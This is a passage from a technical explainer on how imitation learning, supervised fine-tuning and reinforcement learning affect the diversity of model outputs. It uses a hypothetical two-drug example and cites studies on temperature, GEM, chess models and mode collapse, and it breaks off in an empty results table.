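$$L = \arg\min_{L} \big|\hat{v}(s) - v(a_{t:t+L})\big|, \qquad 0.5\,T \le L \le 1.5\,T,$$

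and stretches or compresses that stretch of the recording to $T$ actions. Suppose a chunk has 20 actions and the network predicts 9 cm of movement. A slow operator who covers 6 cm in 20 actions needs 30 to cover 9 cm, and a fast one who covers 12 cm needs 15. After the adjustment, both chunks cover 9 cm in 20 actions, and each still follows its operator's path. Averaging is safe here because any speed between the two would usually work, though not in a task like table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

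Correcting for differences in speed in both the pretraining data and the data for the final tasks raised the average score on four real-robot tasks from 0.46 to 0.53, where 1 means that the robot completed every step. Extra data can also make up for these differences, but Shi and colleagues needed 2.5 times as much pretraining data to get the same improvement.

They also varied the number of demonstrations for two final tasks. With 15 demonstrations, the correction raised the score from 0.38 to 0.53 for wiping a table and from 0.35 to 0.52 for making a sandwich. More data narrowed the advantage, and scores reached 0.93 with the correction and 0.83 without it for the table, and 0.79 and 0.70 for the sandwich. According to their fitted curves for the sandwich task, doubling the data removes about 22% of the remaining shortfall without the correction and 23% with it, so the uncorrected policy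 never catches up. For the table, the figures are 37% and 50%, so the uncorrected policy's shortfall grows relative to the corrected policy's.

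## Language models fine-tuned on several experts' answers

Developers who fine-tune language models also pool answers from many people, who often answer the same question differently. In a hypothetical case, physicians read a description of a patient and write a short plan. Of these physicians, 60% write "drug 1, review in 2 days" and 40% write "drug 2, review in 7 days". Drug 1 works quickly but needs an early check for side effects, while drug 2 is gentler but takes a week to show any result. Both plans are sound, but swapping their review dates would make both worse.

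A regression policy predicting the number of days would choose $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 7 = 4$, which suits neither drug. Training a language model on the same answers averages probabilities instead of numbers of days, so the model does not write "4 days".

### Averaging probabilities instead of answers

A language model chooses each word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary, giving every entry a probability. Fine-tuning uses *cross-entropy*, the standard loss for policies that output probabilities. Bishop's point about classification therefore applies, and after "drug" the best prediction is 0.6 for "1" and 0.4 for "2". The fact that 4 lies between 2 and 7 doesn't affect the loss, so "4" gets no probability as a review date.

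The model writes the drug first and the review date afterwards. If it has learned how the date depends on the drug, it reproduces the two plans in their original proportions. If it draws the date without regard to the drug, it gets each part right on average and still writes a mismatched plan 48% of the time:

| Plan | Parts linked | Parts drawn independently |
|---|---|---|
| Drug 1, review in 2 days | 60% | 36% |
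| Drug 2, review in 7 days | 40% | 16% |
| Drug 1, review in 7 days | 0% | 24% |
| Drug 2, review in 2 days | 0% | 24% |

The linked model shows mixture behaviour. Every plan it writes makes sense, but a clinic that asks about the same patient in two separate conversations gets different plans 48% of the time. Within one conversation, the model can keep to its first plan because that plan stays in its input.

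A real model may not reproduce the proportions so exactly. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found in *Echo Chamber* that a small model wrote 62% of its maths solutions in one dataset's format and 28% in another's, and that these shares stayed similar when the researchers doubled the first dataset.

### What makes the link fail

The model can match the date to the drug only if the drug's name is in its input when it chooses the date and it has learned to use that name. Some software is built in a way that prevents this. For example, if a program fills in a medical form with a separate request for each box, and no request includes the other answers, the model samples the drug and the date independently.

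Always taking the most probable word does not fix this. Suppose 40% of physicians write "drug 1, review in 2 days", 30% write "drug 2, review in 7 days" and 30% write "drug 3, review in 7 days". The most common drug is drug 1 and the most common review interval is 7 days, so the form pairs drug 1 with a 7-day review, which no physician wrote.

A model can also fail to use the drug's name even when it is in the context, because learning which date goes with which drug barely lowers the average loss. Predicting the date from the drug lowers the loss by 0.67 nats on the one word that gives the date, or about 0.002 nats per word over a 300-word answer. A developer who watches only the average loss could easily overlook a model that pairs the drug with the wrong date in half its plans.

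The link between a model's choice of drug and the text that follows can also be too strong. If the physicians chose drug 2 because of a kidney test that the prompt omits, a model that happens to write "drug 2" may then describe the patient's weak kidneys. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

After training, the developer still has to choose how the model picks words from its probabilities. The usual control is the *temperature*, $T$, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

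$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most probable words even more likely to be chosen. *Greedy decoding*, the limit as $T$ approaches zero, always chooses the most probable word.

Lowering the temperature strengthens an imperfect link between the drug and the date. If the model gives the right date a probability of 95% after writing the drug, 5% of its plans are mismatched at a temperature of 1, about 0.3% at 0.5 and 19% at 2. Lowering the temperature also removes the less common plan, as the middle column of the next table shows.

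In the last column, the physicians who prefer drug 1 word their plans differently from one another. A third begin with "Start", a third with "Give" and a third with "Prescribe", so each of these openings has a 20% share of all plans. Everyone who prefers drug 2 begins with "Use".

| Temperature | Drug 1 / drug 2, one opening each | Drug 1 / drug 2, three openings for drug 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% |
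| 0.5 | 69% / 31% | 43% / 57% |
| 0.2 | 88% / 12% | 9% / 91% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |

Greedy decoding now picks the minority's plan every time, because "Use" is the most common first word. If the physicians' wording varied only after the drug's name, greedy decoding would choose drug 1 again. Searching for the most probable complete answer would not solve the problem, because each full version of the drug 1 plan has a share of only 20%, whether the wording varies before or after the drug's name.

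A developer can reliably find the majority's plan by sampling many answers at a temperature of 1, grouping them by plan and counting the answers in each group. This takes more computing time, and someone has to decide which answers express the same plan.

### Several solutions to each problem

Most fine-tuning datasets give one answer for each question, so the model never sees two experts respond to the same prompt. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, tested whether a model benefits from seeing several answers to the same question. They used maths problems with 16 worked solutions each, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 300 examples, made up of either 300 problems with one solution each or 100 problems with three each.

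Ju and colleagues had a language model judge 1,600 of the problems, and it found that in 58% of them all the solutions followed essentially the same strategy. The researchers therefore built a measure of how much two solutions differ. A language model summarises each solution in three to five steps, and a program matches each step of the shorter summary to the most similar step of the longer one. The score is the average distance between the matched steps. It is low when one solution only adds detail to the other and high when they use different methods.

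The table gives results on the hardest problems in MATH500, a standard test. Pass@16 is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct.

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| One random solution per problem | 49.3% | 77.4% |
| Three random solutions, random problems | 49.1% | 77.2% |
| Three differing solutions, random problems | 50.9% | 77.4% |
| Three random solutions, problems with varied solutions | 49.8% | 78.4% |
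| Three differing solutions, problems with varied solutions | 52.6% | 79.3% |
| All 16 solutions | 47.2% | 77.8% |

Adding solutions at random had no effect, but performance improved when the researchers chose problems that can be solved in several ways and solutions that differ. Training on three differing solutions instead of one random solution raised pass@16 by an average of 2.8 percentage points across three tests, while pass@1 stayed similar. The gains are small. The 1.9-point gain in the table amounts to two or three problems out of 134, averaged over four runs, and the largest gain, 5 points, came from a competition with only 30 problems.

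The model's own answers became slightly more varied on problems it solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, and less varied on those it nearly always solved. The advantage remained after a round of reinforcement learning.

Still, the experiment found no sign that different strategies interfere with each other in text as they did in robot demonstrations. The early steps of a worked solution show which method it uses, so the later steps can continue with that method. *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving* (2025) also reports that models with more varied solutions tend to solve more problems, whether they get one attempt or ten. This is a correlation, and it could arise because more capable models know more methods.

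### Several teachers

Developers often replace human writers with other models. In *distillation*, a *student* model learns from the output of one or more *teachers*. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) argues that no single teacher is best in every domain and that the most suitable one changes as the student learns, which is a good reason to use several.

*Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) compares three ways of using several teachers on the same problem. A developer can choose among their finished solutions, have another model merge them, or have the teachers build one solution together, step by step. Merging, unlike choosing, can mix two plans, so the merging model has to keep together the parts that depend on each other. With the physicians' plans, it would have to keep a review in 2 days with drug 1.

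A teacher's solutions can also differ from a student's predictions in ways unrelated to strategy. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter student on maths problems. The teacher's solutions contained many "confident conflicts", places where the student predicted a different next word with high confidence. These often involved spaces, line breaks, mathematical symbols and digits. Copying a fixed set of solutions word for word therefore trains the student on the teacher's notation and layout as well as its reasoning, and can damage other abilities. With several teachers, the student would be trained on several sets of these habits, so the number of words on which the teachers differ would be a poor measure of how often their methods conflict.

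In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful conflict between teacher models but found a different problem. They trained three specialist teachers, in maths, programming and following instructions, and combined them in one student with 3 billion parameters. The student wrote its own answers, and the specialist for that kind of question scored each word. At first, the student gained only 35.6% of the improvement available from sending every question to the right specialist.

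The length of the answers seemed to hold the student back more than disagreement between the teachers over individual words, as Gao and colleagues measured it. Prompts about following instructions made up 20.3% of the total, but their answers were so short that they supplied only 0.99% of the words used in training. Gao and colleagues rebalanced the domains, shifted training towards those where the student was furthest behind and kept its scores up to date. The student then achieved 83.4% of the possible improvement.

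Each prompt in this experiment had one teacher, so the teachers never gave conflicting answers to the same question. The result shows that a student can combine different specialities, but not what it does when two teachers recommend different drugs for one patient.

The imbalance also affects pooled human answers. When training averages over words, a physician who writes 500 words has ten times the influence of one who writes 50. Length need not change the 60/40 split between the plans, because each answer names the drug only once, but the model will mostly pick up the tone and layout of the physician who writes more.

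### How fine-tuning narrows a model's answers

Fine-tuned models give less varied answers than they did before fine-tuning, although in theory cross-entropy preserves the proportions in the data. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this loss of variety on six models from different families. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers, and sampled several responses to each test prompt.

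The table shows how much the wording of the responses overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the three models that had only been pretrained. Lower scores mean more variety. GEM and TOFU are alternative loss functions designed to preserve variety.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 12.7 | 44.5 | 27.7 | 21.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.9 | 45.0 | 27.0 | 21.3 |
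| Pythia-12B | 8.4 | 35.9 | 17.6 | 16.1 |

The fine-tuned models also wrote better answers. Another language model rated Mistral's answers 3.8 out of 5 before fine-tuning and 4.2 after, so some of the lost variety was probably rambling. The variety scores measure wording, and two conflicting plans can share most of their words. But TOFU also did best on NoveltyBench, which compares the meaning of responses.

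Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the narrowing to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting alternatives it learned in pretraining.

The way developers collect answers makes both more likely. The 60/40 split gives the lowest loss when many physicians have answered the same prompt. If each patient appears once, with one physician's plan, the loss for that patient is lowest when the model gives that plan a probability of 100%. A model trained on the same examples several times can approach this by memorising them. It then learns the 60/40 split only to the extent that it treats similar patients alike.

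Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trace how fine-tuning reduces diversity word by word. Suppose a model gives four words probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the recorded answer contains the third. One training step changes the words' scores, from which the model calculates its probabilities, in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The scores of all the other words fall, even if some of them were also sensible choices. If the recorded answer is "I like coffee", for example, the step also makes "tea" less likely. Training continues to push the scores this way until the recorded word has all the probability.

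### Losses that leave room for alternatives

Li and colleagues' remedy, GEM, raises the probability of the recorded word by taking more from the leading alternatives and less from the rare ones. In GEM's simplest form, each training step takes probability only from the most probable word, and training on an example stops once the recorded word is the most probable. Greedy decoding then gives the recorded answer, and the other words keep most of their probability.

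The practical version is smoother. For a recorded word $y$ it minimises

$$L = -\log f(y) + \sum_v q(v)\,\log f(v), \qquad q(v) \propto f(v)^{1/\beta},$$

where $f$ is the model's distribution over the vocabulary and the program treats $q$ as fixed during each step. With $\beta = 1$ the training steps are the same as for cross-entropy. With $\beta = 0.7$, the value that Li and colleagues used, the four scores in the example change by −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06, so the rarest word loses less. The pressure also fades sooner. If the recorded word has a probability of 90% and a single rival has the rest, the push is 0.04 instead of 0.10.

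With unlimited data, the best policy under GEM is proportional to $p^{\beta}$, where $p$ is the demonstrators' distribution. The physicians' 60/40 split would become about 57/43. GEM therefore makes the answers somewhat more even than the data, but it cannot distinguish rare strategies from rare mistakes. A dangerous plan that 1% of physicians wrote would make up about 4% of the model's answers.

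Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy applied to the model's probabilities at a temperature of $\beta$, so an ideal GEM model sampled at a temperature of 0.7 would give exactly 60/40 again. They argue that training in the usual way and raising the temperature afterwards would still give different results in practice, because fine-tuning is too short to reach the ideal solution under either loss, and GEM changes the pretrained model less along the way.

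Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers come from several models. Training with GEM, an alternative to cross-entropy, kept the entropy of the model's output at 0.76, against 0.42 with cross-entropy. On a programming test, the share of problems solved in at least one of 100 attempts was 75.5% with cross-entropy and 82.5% with GEM, while success on a single attempt was almost the same (32.6% against 32.7%).

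TOFU combines GEM with extra weight for words to which the model assigns low probability, much as the Behavior Transformer's loss gives extra weight to rare bins. The resulting models solve more problems when allowed several attempts, but a single attempt is sometimes much less likely to succeed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, TOFU raised the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0%. The average success rate of a single attempt fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, the largest drop in the paper's maths results. On the other combinations of model and test, the drop was between zero and about 4 points.

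### Chess models that beat the players they copied

Preserving every alternative makes less sense when many of the alternatives are mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of online chess games, limiting each model to games between players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text included only the moves and results, not the board or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels of difficulty.

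At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above those of any player whose games they had learned from. The third model did not surpass the best players in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal copy cannot do this at a temperature of 1. If $k$ experts contribute equally, the model's policy is the average of theirs, and its expected score $R$ is the average of their scores:

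$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

Greedy decoding acts as a vote among the experts. Suppose one player always finds the best move in openings but picks at random among ten moves in endgames, and another does the reverse. If both phases are equally common, each player is right 55% of the time. In either phase, the average of their policies gives the best move a probability of 55% and each of the nine others 5%. A model that learns this average is right 55% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1, but always right with greedy decoding. The proof requires only that the most probable move be better, on average, than the best expert's play. A single expert who makes random slips can satisfy this condition. Sammut noticed this "clean-up effect" in autopilots.

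In the chess games, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of only about 2 percentage points per position. The gains were concentrated in a few positions, where they could exceed 5 points. This fits the idea that weaker players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that one model failed to improve because its players' choices varied too little. In common positions, weaker players' moves varied more. Players rated 1000 may play like players rated 1500 who make random errors, but the same may not hold between 1500 and 2000. Three datasets are too few to establish this, and stronger players may also share more of their misunderstandings. Zhang and colleagues stress that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond those of human experts.

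### Errors that cancel and strategies that conflict

The vote works when the experts agree on what is right and scatter when they are wrong. Four possible sets of answers from physicians show how much depends on this:

| What the physicians wrote | Sound plans at temperature 1 | Sound plans with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| One sound plan (70%) and three different errors (10% each) | 70% | 100% |
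| One sound plan (40%) and one shared error (60%) | 40% | 0% |
| Two sound plans (60% and 40%) | 100% | 100%, always the same plan |
| Three sound plans (20% each) and one shared error (40%) | 60% | 0% |

In the first case, low temperature removes errors that only a few physicians made. In the second, it makes the model repeat a common error every time. In the third, there are no errors to remove, so it only eliminates a strategy. In the fourth, most physicians are right but are divided among three strategies, so the model gives the error because it is the most common single answer.

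Voting works better when the errors vary, but it can fail when several sound strategies split the vote. A developer who knows which strategies are sound can combine their votes before choosing, but the recorded answers alone do not show which ones are sound.

Chess suits the method because the rules define who won and each move has a standard spelling. But Zhang and colleagues' models write moves one character at a time. If 20% of players made each of three knight moves and 40% made a pawn move, greedy decoding first chooses the letter N, for knight, because the knight moves total 60%. It then produces a move that only 20% of the players made. The researchers also found that lower temperatures improved language models' scores on a reading test in which each question has a reference answer. Neither test covers the harder case of open-ended questions, where good answers differ in substance.

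### Should a model match its demonstrators at all?

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that matching the demonstrators' distribution is usually the wrong goal. A competitor at the International Mathematical Olympiad needs only one complete, correct solution to a problem to get full marks. There are an enormous number of such solutions, differing in method, wording and even punctuation, and the competitor gains nothing by producing each one as often as other people do. Similarly, a model that always recommends drug 1 serves the patient as well as one that alternates, if both plans are equally good.

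Joshi and colleagues therefore assume nothing about the demonstrators' habits, only that the rule that determines which answers are correct belongs to a known, finite list of candidates. They then prove that maximum likelihood, the principle behind cross-entropy training, can fail no matter how many demonstrations there are.

For example, suppose there are 20 possible answers and two candidate rules. The first rule accepts 10 answers, the second accepts 11, and only one answer satisfies both. The experts always give that shared answer. The learner has to pick one rule and spread its probability evenly over the answers that rule accepts. Maximum likelihood picks the first rule, because it gives the experts' answer a probability of 1/10 instead of 1/11. If the second rule is correct, the model is right only one time in ten. More demonstrations do not help, because every one favours the first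 rule.

Always giving the shared answer would have been safe under both rules. Joshi and colleagues' method looks for such answers:

1. Start with a weight of 1 for every candidate rule.
2. For each new question, give the answer whose supporting rules have the greatest total weight.
3. Look at the expert's answer. Remove every rule that rejects it, and double the weight of any rule that accepts it but rejects the learner's answer.

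When the experts are always right, the total weight never grows. Rules that accept only the expert's answer double in weight, but rules that accept only the learner's answer are removed, and these had at least as much weight. The true rule's weight doubles every time the learner makes a mistake, so with $|\mathcal{R}|$ rules at the start and $M$ mistakes, $2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|$. With 1,024 candidate rules, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, regardless of how many correct answers each question has.

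The proof does not show that ordinary fine-tuning fails in practice, because its small case forces the learner to spread its probability evenly, whereas a real network trained on the same answer every time would repeat it. The method also cannot be run directly on a language model, since it has to weigh every candidate rule and search all possible answers. It is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the experts, while the chess models did better than the experts they learned from.

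The argument also holds only if there is one standard of correctness. If drug 2 suits patients with a condition that the record omits, always prescribing drug 1 harms some of them. A hospital that wants to know how physicians treat this illness needs the 60/40 split itself.

Even when only correctness counts, varied answers help if the learner can give several and needs only one to be right. Joshi and colleagues extend their method to this case by choosing each additional answer to satisfy rules that the earlier answers fail. With $k$ answers per question, the limit on mistakes falls to $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal{R}|$. For 1,024 rules, the limit is 5 mistakes with three answers per question, compared with 10 with one answer.

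## Why reinforcement learning concentrates on one strategy

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which changes what counts as a good policy. The cross-entropy loss used in fine-tuning is lowest when a model matches the physicians' 60/40 split between the two sound plans. If the model writes the drug 2 plan only 1% of the time, its loss on the choice of plan rises from 0.67 to 1.85. A grader that gives 1 point to any sound plan and 0 to any unsound one gives both models the same average reward, so a model can score as well with one sound plan as with both.

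Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone inevitably makes a language model's distribution degenerate. This follows if a single answer has the highest reward. If several answers tie, every mixture of them is optimal, and the mixture the model ends up with depends on the course of training.

### How the more common strategy pulls ahead

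Suppose a fine-tuned model writes the drug 1 plan 60% of the time, the drug 2 plan 20% of the time, and a mismatched plan, which is wrong, the other 20%. It calculates these probabilities from scores $z_i$ with the softmax formula, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. *Policy gradient* methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, change the scores in the direction that raises the average reward, $J = \sum_i p_i r_i$. For each score, the slope is

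$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J).$$

The term in brackets is the *advantage*, the amount by which an option beats the average. Here the average reward is 0.8.

| Plan | Probability | Advantage | Change in score (proportional to) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.12 |
| Drug 2 | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.04 |
| Mismatched | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

The two sound plans have the same advantage, but the score for drug 1 rises three times as fast because the model writes that plan three times as often. The ratio between the plans therefore grows beyond 3:1, whereas it would stay the same if both scores rose equally. The larger ratio then makes the next step even more unequal.

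Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule. If $a_i$ is the advantage of option $i$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Following this rule in very small steps from the starting point above gives:

| Plans that are sound | Drug 1's share of the sound plans |
|---|---|
| 80% (start) | 75% |
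| 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. Their argument for a self-reinforcing loop treats the advantage as constant, but in this example it shrinks towards zero as the mismatched plans disappear. The share of drug 1 still approaches 100%, but ever more slowly, and each tenfold cut in errors takes roughly ten times as many steps as the one before. If the model had written only sound plans from the start, the average update would have been zero and the split would not have changed.

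### Sampling noise

In practice, training estimates the average update from a limited number of sampled answers. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the randomness of this sampling reduces the variety of answers even after every answer is correct.

One analysis treats planning as finding a route through a network of points, and trains a cloned policy further with a policy gradient that gives a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 for any other. Once the policy takes only valid steps, further training does not change its scores for those steps on average, but its probabilities for them become more uneven on average.

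Training can come to favour one of two sound plans even when the average change to their scores is zero. Suppose a model chooses drug 1 60% of the time and drug 2 40% of the time, and training samples one plan at a time with a step size of 1. If it samples drug 1, that plan's score rises by 0.4 and the other's falls by 0.4. If it samples drug 2, that plan's score rises by 0.6 and the other's falls by 0.6. The average change is zero, since $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.4 \times 0.6$, but the new split is either 77/23 or 31/69, and both are more lopsided than 60/40. With realistic, smaller steps, a single draw can make the split more even, but on average the split still becomes more lopsided. A plan that has become rare also has few chances to recover, because the model seldom samples it.

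Wang and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer on a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the policy reached and kept 100% accuracy on its training pairs, but the number of different valid routes in 100 samples kept falling until only one remained for each pair. Accuracy on new pairs also fell as training continued.

The proof assumes that every correct answer earns the full reward. Many developers instead use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. When every answer in a group is correct, the group produces no update, so this kind of drift stops. The drift can continue while groups contain wrong answers, because chance determines which correct strategies appear alongside them.

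Rare strategies may not appear among the sampled answers. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this *selection bias*. A correct answer with probability $p$ appears at least once among $N$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With eight samples, that is over 99.9% for a strategy with a probability of 60%, 83% for one with 20% and 15% for one with 2%. A strategy that isn't sampled receives no reward and loses probability to those that are rewarded.

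Gai and colleagues also describe a *reinforcement bias*, by which common correct answers gain more probability than rare ones. If training finds both sound plans and eliminates the mismatched one, drug 1 rises from 60% to 75% and drug 2 from 20% to 25%. Drug 1 gains 15 points and drug 2 gains 5, but both grow by a factor of 1.25, so their ratio stays at 3:1. In the setting the paper analyses, only selection bias changes the balance between correct answers.

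### What a KL penalty aims for

To keep a model close to its starting policy $\pi_0$, developers often subtract a penalty of weight $\beta$ from the reward. The training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

which uses the reverse direction of KL divergence. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study this optimum by comparing the probabilities of two answers:

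$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays at its starting value for any positive $\beta$. If they differ, a small $\beta$ magnifies the difference. With a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the ratio shifts toward the higher-reward answer by a factor of more than $10^{43}$.

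The effect on strategies depends on how finely training can distinguish good answers from bad ones. Suppose the policy initially chooses strategy A 30% of the time and strategy B 70% of the time, and A succeeds 90% of the time while B succeeds 80% of the time. If the policy can choose between the strategies but can't influence what happens next, as when a robot picks one of two grips and the object sometimes slips by chance, each strategy's reward is its success rate. After training, the ratio of A to B is then $(0.3/0.7)\,e^{0.1/\beta}$.

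In the other case, training can also favour right answers over wrong ones within each strategy. For example, a given solution to a maths problem is always right or always wrong, so the policy can drop the wrong ones and keep the rest. As $\beta$ approaches zero, each strategy's probability becomes proportional to how often the model originally wrote a correct answer using that strategy. That is $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ for A and $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ for B, which gives A a share of about 33%.

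| $\beta$ | A's share, choosing only between strategies | A's share, also telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 76% | 33% |
| 0.01 | above 99.9% | 33% |

In the first case, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.01$ almost never uses a strategy that works 80% of the time, and it succeeds 90% of the time. In the second, the optimal policy keeps both strategies and succeeds almost every time. Real training probably falls between the two, because a model that has learned which solutions are right on its training problems will still make mistakes on new ones.

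*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* appears to contradict *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The second paper correctly proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the starting policy could produce, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice. In the first paper, GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a policy is multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability. A policy that starts with a 99/1 split between two correct strategies fails this standard even if reinforcement learning preserves the split exactly.

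### Why training can miss the optimum

With a small positive $\beta$, the optimum for the physicians' plans is 75% drug 1 and 25% drug 2, the same ratio as at the start. Without a penalty, the policy gradient had pushed drug 1 to 91% of the sound plans by the time accuracy reached 99%. Adding a penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ then would do little at first, because the reward would still push the plans apart about 36 times as strongly as the penalty pulled them back. The penalty would outweigh the reward only after the mismatched plans had become much rarer, and training may end before then.

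Sampling adds to the problem because the program usually estimates the penalty from the model's own answers. If a strategy never appears in those answers, the penalty doesn't directly raise its probability. With $\beta = 0$, nothing pulls the model back towards the starting ratio.

A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the starting model, but it also preserves wrong answers. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum still gives the mismatched plan a probability of 8%. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in their route-planning test, where stronger penalties preserved more routes but lowered training accuracy. They argue that the penalty helps when the starting model is already capable but limits improvement when that model is weak.

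The formulas above also treat each problem separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies the effect of this sharing when a model rewards itself without access to correct answers. Narrowing on any one problem slows as the number of training problems grows, but a change shared across problems does not slow and can drive the collapse. The paper also describes a second kind of sharing that protects against collapse.

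### Training on problems the model can already solve

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines which updates are worth making in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer. If a model gets one of eight sampled answers right, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. Further training on the problem can hardly improve pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, but it can still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often.

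The estimate is rough, because one success in eight can be luck. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries. Its pass@256 on that problem is 92%, which leaves at most 8 percentage points to gain.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 maths problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, without a KL penalty. The share of problems on which it got at least seven of eight answers right rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training went to problems that were nearly solved. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

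Despite the decline, the model learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. It lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder tests. These figures measure how many problems the model could solve, not which strategies it kept.

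Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much raising its success rate is expected to improve pass@k. In training they used eight samples and $k = 16$, which gives weights of 6.0 for a problem with no successes, 2.1 for one success, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. The method skips problems with four or more. It also reduces the reward for correct answers relative to the penalty for wrong ones, a technique from earlier work. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, pass@1 rose from the starting model's 28.5% to 37.1%, slightly below GRPO's 39.6%, and pass@256 stayed at 78.5%.

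Stopping training early is simpler. Chen and colleagues used the earlier technique alone and compared stopping after 5 epochs with stopping after 20. On another test, MinervaMath, pass@256 was higher after 5 epochs (79.4% compared with 77.9%), but pass@1 was lower (36.0% compared with 38.9%).

### Giving rare correct answers a larger reward

Other remedies change the reward itself. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, chooses the correct answer $z$ that the starting policy finds most probable and gives every other correct answer $y$ a bonus:

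$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_0(z) - \log \pi_0(y)\big).$$

Substituting this into the optimum cancels the starting probabilities, so all correct answers become equally likely. For the physicians' plans at $\beta = 0.01$, the reward for drug 2 rises only from 1 to 1.011. This increase is too small to stop drug 1 from pulling ahead at first, but the bonus still applies after the mismatched plans have gone.

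Gai and colleagues' method, differential smoothing, uses almost the same bonus. It subtracts $\gamma \log \pi_0(y)$ from the reward of a correct answer, which raises the optimal ratio between two correct answers, $\pi_0(y_1)/\pi_0(y_2)$, to the power $1-\gamma/\beta$. With $\gamma = \beta$, the correct answers become equally likely, as in MARA. With $\gamma = \beta/2$, a 3:1 ratio becomes about 1.7:1. For wrong answers, the method instead penalises the less probable ones more. The practical version uses the model's recent probabilities instead of the starting ones.

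Gai and colleagues compared this version with GRPO at different numbers of attempts per problem. The table shows the change in the percentage of problems solved, relative to the starting model:

| Attempts per problem | GRPO | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
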